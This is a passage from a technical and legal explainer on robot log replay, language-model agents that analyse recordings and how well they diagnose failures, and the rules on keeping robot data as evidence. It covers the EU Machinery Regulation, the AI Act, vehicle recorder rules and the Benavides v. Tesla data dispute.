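Few published studies measure how closely a replay matches the original run. In one, *Mixed-Reality Robot Behavior Replay* (2022), a physical robot repeated a recorded drive and ended a few centimetres from its original destination. An error of that size could leave the gripper above the wrong compartment when the robot next tries to put something down.

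A team can measure the accuracy of its replays by running the unchanged software on the recording, say 20 times, and comparing the results with the recorded outputs. Suppose the failure appears in only 8 of the 20 replays. A single successful replay with the repaired software is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the unrepaired software also succeeds 60% of the time. Even five successes in a row would happen about 8% of the time (0.6⁵) if the repair had no effect. If the failure appears in all 20 replays of the unchanged software and in none of 20 with the repair, the repair almost certainly made the difference.

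### Language models that query recordings

Language models can do some of the searching and comparing. Besides writing search queries, Foxglove's built-in agent answers questions about a recording's topics, schemas and messages, builds layouts and writes scripts, according to Foxglove's *Agent sidebar*. It is on by default except on Enterprise plans, where an administrator must enable it. The user must approve any changes, according to Foxglove's *Agents*.

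Teams can also connect an outside agent, such as Claude Code, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard link between AI models and tools. Foxglove's *Local MCP server* describes an agent that reads a failing software test, finds the matching recording and opens it with suitable panels. The server requires the desktop app, a developer seat and a Pro, Enterprise or Academic plan. Most of its tools run on the user's machine, according to Foxglove's *Connect your own agent (MCP)*, but an outside agent normally sends what it reads to the company that runs its model. A team with sensitive recordings may want to check what the agent sends before connecting it.

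ROS users without Foxglove can use an MCP server developed by Fu, Salimpour and colleagues (2025), which lets language models analyse, process and display ROS and ROS 2 bags in response to requests in ordinary language.

Foxglove's *Introducing the agentic data platform for physical AI* says that every answer the platform gives cites the topic, time stamp or schema it came from. It suggests asking for every run in which localisation confidence fell below 0.6, which is a well-defined search whose result a person can check. A question such as "why did the robot stop?" is harder, because a citation can show that a value is in the recording but not that it caused the stop. Foxglove doesn't seem to have published any accuracy figures for such questions.

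Models can also help find patterns across many failures. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025), a vision-language model generated an explanation for each failure from perception data, a task description and the robot's executed plan. The system then grouped similar explanations. The researchers tested it on kitchen tasks, using 100 simulated videos and 30 recordings of a real robot arm. In one case, the model correctly identified that the robot had dropped a pot while carrying it. Such an explanation can help a team count dropped objects, but someone still has to find out why the gripper lost its hold.

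### How often models find the cause

Seegers and colleagues tested language models on 12 real incidents with Volvo's vehicles. The models received the staff's report, a recording of several gigabytes and the code from before the repair. The researchers compared a single agent with a system of several agents that analysed the same evidence separately, each with a different method. Conventional software first selected the relevant signals and events, then a model condensed them into a timeline.

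Dan tested models on 94 simulated navigation tasks with known faults. Without seeing the code, they had to choose the cause from a list.

| Test | Correct |
|---|---|
| Seegers and colleagues: single agent finds the faulty file | 8 of 12 |
| Seegers and colleagues: several agents find the faulty file | 10 of 12 |
| Dan: Claude Opus 5.5 chooses its own measurements and names both faults | 10 of 50 |
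| Dan: four models receive the same measurements | 27 to 38 of 94 |
| Dan: the same models also receive the simulator's output for each possible cause | 89 to 94 of 94 |

In the Volvo test, a difference of two incidents is weak evidence that several agents are better than one, and the median cost per incident was $8.69 for several agents, compared with $0.94 for one. The system counted as correct if the faulty file appeared among its three highest-ranked explanations. That is a generous standard, and a system can meet it without explaining the fault correctly. One expert accepted at least one of the three explanations in nine incidents, but the other accepted one in only four. In three incidents, the system found the right file but neither expert accepted any of its explanations.

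An engineer can benefit from a model's timeline without trusting its diagnosis. Both experts judged that the timeline narrowed the search at least to the right area in eight incidents, including two in which neither expert accepted an explanation.

In early experiments, a single agent struggled with wrong times in the reports, adopted causes suggested by the staff and settled too quickly on the first plausible explanation. Seegers and colleagues therefore removed the reporter's theory from the description and gave it to only one agent, which had to look for evidence for and against it. In one incident, the single-agent system followed a misleading theory. In another, only the agent that knew the reporter's theory found a fully correct explanation, so such theories are worth testing separately instead of discarding.

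Dan's results suggest that models have trouble predicting what each possible cause would produce. The measurements they received were enough to identify the cause, since only the true cause would produce all of them in the simulator. When the models wrote down their own predictions first, their accuracy didn't measurably improve. When they were given the simulator's predictions, they were almost always right. A simple program that chose measurements at random and compared them with the same predictions was right in 47 of the 50 tasks with two faults.

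This method would probably help less with a physical robot. Dan's "robot" was a simulation, so the simulator could predict its behaviour exactly. Friction, sensor noise and people's behaviour would make predictions about a real robot less accurate. The scoring was strict, because an answer that named only the fault behind the visible failure counted as wrong if a second fault was present.

Access to the code made repair much easier but didn't ensure a complete diagnosis. Claude Opus 5.5's repairs passed every hidden check in 49 of the 50 tasks with two faults, but only 17 of those repairs removed both faults. However, 18 of the 32 remaining faults were configuration values whose correct settings weren't in the documentation.

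### Checking a model's answer

Suppose an agent answers, "The robot stopped at 14:03:12 because localisation confidence fell to 0.4." An engineer can check this in a few steps:

- Open the cited message and confirm the value, the topic and which kind of time stamp the agent used.
- Check the order of events. If the robot began to brake at 14:03:11 and the clocks agree, the later fall in confidence didn't cause the braking.
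- Search other runs for the same value. If confidence fell to 0.4 forty times last week and the robot stopped only twice, something else must have contributed.
- Resimulate the planner with the confidence held at its normal value. If it still orders a stop, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

Claims that something is absent need extra care. "The detector found no obstacle" may be true, but the agent might give the same answer if the recording didn't include the detector's topic. The engineer should check that the topic contains messages from the period in question and that none are missing.

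For counts and comparisons, it's better to ask the agent for the query or script, not just the result, so that a colleague can read and rerun it. The engineer can also test the agent on old failures whose causes the team has confirmed. The test should leave out later notes and code changes that reveal the cause. Seegers and colleagues did this by using the code from before each repair.

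## Keeping records for investigators, regulators and courts

Engineers can rely on their own team's log because they know how the team made it. After an accident, outsiders need the data too, and they may blame the company that holds it. They therefore need reasons to trust the recording and a way to get it that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

### How a log becomes evidence

If the warehouse robot breaks a worker's foot and a court asks for the recording two years later, an ordinary developer's log could be inadequate as evidence in several ways.

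Developers add and drop recorded signals as they work, so the contents of a robot's log may change from week to week. An outsider who finds no rejected detections in the log can't tell whether nobody recorded them or somebody removed them. A dated list of the signals that every robot records would make this clear.

Somebody may have altered the file. The checksums in an MCAP file reveal accidental damage, but anyone who edits a chunk can also compute a new checksum for it. A hash chain gives better protection. A cryptographic hash function H turns data into a short code, and finding different data with the same code is practically impossible. The code for each record mᵢ also depends on the code before it:

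hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, mᵢ)

If somebody changes record 500, every code from h₅₀₀ onwards changes. The company could still recompute the whole chain to hide the change, so it has to give the latest code to an outsider at regular intervals. If it does this every hour, any later change to data from before the last deposit is detectable, but the company can still edit up to an hour of recent data undetected. The chain also preserves any errors in the original data, such as a wrong time that the camera driver stamped on its images.

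A recorder should write a short entry every second, even when nothing happens, so that investigators can tell a quiet minute from a deleted one. A missing entry then means that the recorder was off or data was lost. The recorder should also log how many messages it dropped.

The team may also have deleted the recording before anyone asks for it. Teams commonly delete large files after weeks, but in the Tesla case described below, the first lawsuit against the company came almost exactly two years after the crash. A team therefore needs a rule that suspends deletion on both the robot and the server as soon as the team learns of an accident.

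Finally, outsiders may be unable to read the data they receive. Fortune (2018) reported that US investigators of a fatal Tesla crash in California had data in a proprietary format that only the company could open. The schemas in an MCAP file solve part of this problem, but investigators would still need documentation to know what the value 7 means in a field called "mode".

### The EU Machinery Regulation

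The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, comes closer than any other law to requiring a recorder in ordinary robots. It applies from 20 January 2027 and contains two separate recording duties.

The machine must keep a log of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine went on sale or into use. The log must remain available for five years after each upload. The machine must also identify the software it needs to operate safely and provide that information at any time in an easily accessible form.

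The other duty covers only machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must record data on how software-based safety systems make safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for one year.

If a fixed program stops the warehouse robot's motors whenever the laser scanner detects something within a metre, the Regulation requires the software log but probably not the decision record. If a neural network that continues to learn decides whether an object is a person and triggers the stop, the Regulation requires both. A network that the maker trained once and then froze is harder to classify, because the Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving".

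Even a robot with a learning policy may have little to record under this rule, which covers only safety functions, meaning those that reduce a risk to people. A VLA that decides where to put a cup isn't performing a safety function, so the rule may not require a record of why it dropped the cup.

The Regulation doesn't specify signals, rates or a file format in these clauses. One maker might save "protective stop, zone 2", while another might save the classifier's score for every object in view. Both could argue they had recorded the decision, but only the second log would help an investigator learn why the robot failed to stop.

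Access to both records is also limited. They exist "exclusively" to demonstrate that the machine conforms to the Regulation's safety requirements, after a reasoned request from a national authority. The clause gives an injured worker, an insurer or an independent researcher no right to the data, so they would have to rely on a court order or another law to get it.

Van der Zwaan (2026) writes that some manufacturers still underestimate how much they have to change before the deadline. He recommends build systems that automatically collect test evidence whenever the tools or configuration change, so that each software build stays linked to its evidence. His company, Solid Sands, sells compiler-testing products, so he has a commercial interest in this advice. The advice is still sensible, because a version number in a five-year log is of little use if nobody can find or rebuild that version.

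### The AI Act's new dates

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically over their lifetime. The logged events must be useful for identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. Providers and professional users must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and authorities can demand access through a reasoned request.

These duties don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, they now apply from 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* links this later date to the product laws in section A of the Act's first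 annex.

Robot makers can't assume the 2028 date applies to them, though. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* lists machinery as a special case, so a maker has to check whether the Act's logging articles apply to its robot directly or whether the Machinery Regulation replaces them. According to the European Parliament's summary, the amendment also narrows the definition of a "safety component". Some robot software may therefore no longer count as high-risk.

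### Road vehicles

Automated cars face more specific rules. UN Regulation No. 157 covers vehicles that can keep their lane and speed without constant attention from the driver. It requires a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, or has a severe failure. Each entry contains a time stamp and, where relevant, a reason, but no images or detections.

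China's mandatory standard GB 44497-2024 took effect for new vehicle models at the start of 2026. It requires more than the UN rule does, including data on the vehicle's motion and surroundings.

The United States instead requires companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance, under an order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in 2021 and amended in June 2025. Companies must report the most serious crashes within five days. The order doesn't require a recorder. NHTSA receives the company's account, and the public gets a version with some details removed.

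| Rule | Machines | Data | Kept for | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, software log | Machinery sold in the EU | Interventions and safety software versions | 5 years after upload | National authorities, to check conformity |
| Machinery Regulation, decision record | "Self-evolving" machinery with some autonomy | Decisions of software-based safety systems | 1 year | National authorities, to check conformity |
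| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | At least 6 months | Provider, professional user, authorities on request |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Vehicles with automated lane keeping | Mode changes, takeover requests, emergencies, failures | About 6 months of use | Depends on national law |
| NHTSA order | Vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance | Crash reports | No recorder required | NHTSA, and the public in part |

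### Which robots fall outside

The Machinery Regulation excludes many machines that people would call robots. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU rules on electrical or radio equipment already cover them, as they normally will for a robot vacuum with Wi-Fi. It also excludes machines designed for the police or the military, and research machines for temporary use in laboratories. Separate laws cover road vehicles and most aircraft.

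A humanoid that does housework is harder to classify. Its maker could call it a household appliance, but it could injure somebody far more seriously than a vacuum cleaner could. Robots that went on sale before 20 January 2027 don't have to meet the new requirements either, and many of them will be working for another decade.

The road rules don't fill these gaps. A delivery robot on the pavement usually isn't legally a motor vehicle, so the UN recorder rule and the NHTSA order normally won't apply to it. In the EU, it probably counts as machinery, which would need a software log but perhaps not a record of its decisions. As of December 2026, neither of the EU recording duties for robots applies yet. Whether an investigator finds useful data in an ordinary robot still depends mostly on what its developers chose to record for their own use.

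### The ethical black box

In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which they called an ethical black box. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) says the device would record all relevant data, including the internal state of the robot's "ethical governor", a component that applies ethical rules to the robot's decisions. The paper calls for different standards for different kinds of robot, a single mandatory standard for driverless cars, and procedures for certifying, fitting and maintaining the devices.

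The paper also says that such a record would let an investigator discover "exactly why" the robot made a wrong decision. That may be true of a governor with a handful of written rules, where the log can show, for example, that rule 3 blocked an action because a person was 0.4 m away. It isn't true of a learned policy, whose internal states have no names, and even with a modular stack the log alone is often not enough to prove the cause.

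*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft open standard. The black box, which can be a device or a software module, securely records sensor data, actuator data and control decisions to support the investigation of accidents and near misses. The draft is a first version for discussion, with others to follow, and has no legal force.

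A software module is much cheaper than a separate device, and most robots could run one. But it shares the robot's computer, power supply and faults. If the computer crashes, the recording ends at the moment an investigator most wants to examine, and anyone with full control of the computer can tamper with the module. A separate device with its own battery avoids these problems but adds weight and cost, which matter more for a small companion robot than for an industrial arm.

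Winfield's group also planned to test the approach with mock accidents, in which volunteers would play the victim, the witnesses and the investigators. In one invented case, a neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed at home while her assistance robot, which should have called for help, wanders aimlessly. Investigators would have to establish whether the robot failed to notice the fall, noticed it but failed to call for help, or caused it.

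An exercise like this can reveal that a log lacks a field the investigators need, or that nobody knows whom to ask for the data. To measure how much a black box improves the findings, a second team would have to investigate the same accident without one, and no such comparison seems to have been published. The closest evidence is the diagnosis experiment by Song and colleagues, but the students who took part had no reason to suspect that anyone had edited the data.

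The standard IEEE 7001 covers transparency more broadly. It defines separate levels, from 0 (none) to 5, for users, the general public, certifiers, accident investigators and expert advisers in legal proceedings. Separate levels are useful because a robot may be more transparent to some groups than to others. A companion robot that answers "why did you do that?" in plain language might rate highly for its user but keep no record for an investigator. The standard is voluntary. People can use it to state which level a robot reaches or should reach, but it does not set the level that any particular robot must have.

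### Benavides v. Tesla

A lawsuit in Florida shows what can happen when the maker holds the only easily accessible copy of a record. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with the driver-assistance system Autopilot on. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked car and then two people standing beside the parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

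Within minutes of the crash, the car had packed its camera, sensor and Autopilot data into a single file, called a "collision snapshot", and uploaded it to Tesla. After the server confirmed receipt, the car marked its own copy for deletion. This was standard practice, according to court testimony reported by Thadani and Siddiqui in the Washington Post article *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*. Deleting the car's copy frees space on its computer, but also leaves Tesla in control of the only copy that anyone can easily open.

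The plaintiffs asked for the data in May 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes what happened next. Tesla produced some video and log data but maintained that it had never received the complete snapshot. In August 2024, the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the entire snapshot from the computers and proof that the car had sent it to Tesla. Tesla then acknowledged that the file had been on its servers all along.

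The two sides explain this differently. Tesla says its staff searched in good faith but didn't find the file. Its system normally indexes a snapshot by the identity number of the car's Autopilot computer, then splits the contents across several servers and indexes them again by trip number. Staff looked for both numbers, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the file. Tesla called this a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. Its lawyer told the Washington Post that the company had been "clumsy", and told the jury that Tesla would never have hidden data that helped its case.

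The plaintiffs say that Tesla indexed the file properly and that somebody later tried to delete it. They also accuse the company of steering the police away from it. A police investigator testified that a Tesla lawyer told him what to write in his request for data, according to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025). He received records from the entertainment system, such as call logs, but not the snapshot.

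The investigator later took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it.

On 14 April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom found a "negligent failure" by Tesla to locate and produce evidence it had held since the start of the litigation. She ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and testing the data, but was not persuaded that it had wilfully withheld information or deliberately tried to destroy evidence. She refused the plaintiffs' request for a default judgment, partly because they now had the data, with three months left before the trial.

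Electrek goes further than the judge and says Tesla was "undeniably" covering up. It also says Tesla gave in only in May 2025, under threat of a sanctions hearing, but the court's April order already records Tesla's admission. But the order doesn't clear Tesla completely, because the judge found the evidence insufficient under the exceptionally high standard of proof that a default judgment requires. The Washington Post also reports that a manager on the Autopilot team testified that somebody at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy. The public record therefore establishes negligence but doesn't fully explain some suspicious details.

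### What the recovered data could settle

Once both sides had the snapshot, they drew opposite conclusions. In the video made from the data, the car detects a vehicle at about 170 feet and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, and plans a path straight through the parked vehicle. Tesla's lawyer said this proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react, while the plaintiffs' lawyer said it proved that the car had failed to warn the driver that the road was ending.

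At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in 1.9 seconds and 116 feet in 1.3 seconds. Both times are shorter than the 2 to 3 seconds that the engineers in the Cruise investigation allowed for a person to react to an unexpected hazard at night. But an attentive driver might well have noticed the signs and reflectors at the end of the road before the software detected anything, so the distances don't show whether Tesla's claim is true. The plaintiffs also said the log data would show that the radar detected the parked car from over 350 feet, or 3.9 seconds, away.

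The record was more useful for narrower questions. It showed that Autopilot was steering and that the driver hadn't braked. According to the plaintiffs' expert, it also contained a map flag marking the area as restricted for automatic steering, but no alert telling the driver to take over. A log can't establish whether a car *should* prevent automatic steering in such an area, because that is a question of design and law.

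In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. In its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025), Tesla argued that the evidence about its data handling was irrelevant to whether the car was defective and had turned the jury against it. According to the motion, the judge had ruled that this evidence could not support punitive damages, but let the plaintiffs cite it in closing arguments as a sign of a guilty conscience. Tesla quoted one of the plaintiffs' own experts, who said afterwards that the jury had understood the punitive damages as a response to the cover-up.

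In February 2026, Judge Bloom rejected Tesla's request to overturn the verdict, saying the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists Tesla's appeal as pending and says a coalition of business groups filed a brief in July 2026 urging the court to throw out the verdict.

The judge's version is more instructive for a robotics team because it could happen to an honest company. In it, Tesla lost track of a file it held, told a court that the file didn't exist, and paid heavily for it. A company can safely say that no recording exists, rather than that it found none, only if it keeps a separate list of every upload. According to Electrek, the plaintiffs' expert used data kept by the car itself to find the file's name, checksum and exact location on Tesla's server.

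When the parties in the case discussed how to examine the Autopilot computer, Tesla proposed switching it on, according to the hacker who helped the plaintiffs. He objected because starting it could launch updates and overwrite the deleted file. The experts instead worked from a complete copy of the memory chip. After a serious accident, a robotics team should copy the robot's storage before anyone restarts it.

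### Should recorders and outside access be mandatory?

The strongest reason for a legal duty to keep records is that the maker benefits from a poor record whenever a good one would show that it was at fault. A recorder with a common format would also let investigators compare accidents across companies. The plaintiffs in Florida succeeded only because the police had kept the computers for five years and a specialist could get into them. Security controls that protect a recording from thieves also block the victim's expert. The same specialist told the Washington Post that he couldn't extract the data from a newer Tesla, because the company has since tightened its controls.

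Cost is a weak objection to a small recorder, because a year of its data would fit on a single ordinary disk. In the data budget used earlier, motion commands, inertial data, positions, detection candidates and message counts come to about 2.2 megabits per second, or about 2 TB a year for one robot working 250 eight-hour shifts. The full log would take up about 750 TB, which makes cost a strong objection to recording everything. Even with a small recorder, makers of cheap robots would have to pay for protected storage, documentation and staff to answer requests, which may cost a small company more than the disk.

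Privacy concerns support the same conclusion. Keeping a year of video from a home or workplace is a serious risk, as leaks of robot recordings have shown. Lists of detections are less revealing, but an employer could still use them to reconstruct when each worker walked down which aisle. The word "exclusively" in the Machinery Regulation can help stop the mandatory record from becoming a surveillance tool, but it also denies access to the injured person, who has the best reason to read it. A rule could instead give anyone harmed in an accident access to the data from the minutes around it.

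Makers also worry about trade secrets, because decision data can reveal thresholds, model behaviour and known weaknesses. Courts have ways to protect these secrets. Judge Bloom's ruling on the Tesla data, for instance, is titled a "sealed order" and only became public later. Accident investigators can also examine data without publishing all of it. The worry justifies limits on who may copy the data and what they may publish, but not letting the company under investigation decide who gets access.

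The hardest objection to answer is that a maker may record only what the rule lists. A log of mode changes like the one in the UN rule would have shown that Uber's software was driving in Tempe, but not that it kept reclassifying the pedestrian and discarding her earlier positions. A longer list would help, but it could still omit the data needed to explain a new kind of failure. A vague duty, such as recording "the decision-making process", avoids this problem but lets each maker choose the easiest interpretation. A better rule would require makers to record a short, fixed list of data and, after any serious accident, to preserve everything else the robot recorded. A maker who fears lawsuits may respond to that duty by recording less.

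Depositing hashes with an outsider would avoid several of these conflicts. When a robot detects a collision, it could send the time, the file's size and its hash to a regulator or another independent body. These details reveal nothing about the recording's contents and take up less than a kilobyte. In the Florida case, they would have shown in 2019 that a snapshot existed, and anyone could later have used them to check that the file Tesla produced was the same one. A company could still withhold the file, so this would help only where a court or an authority already has the power to demand it.
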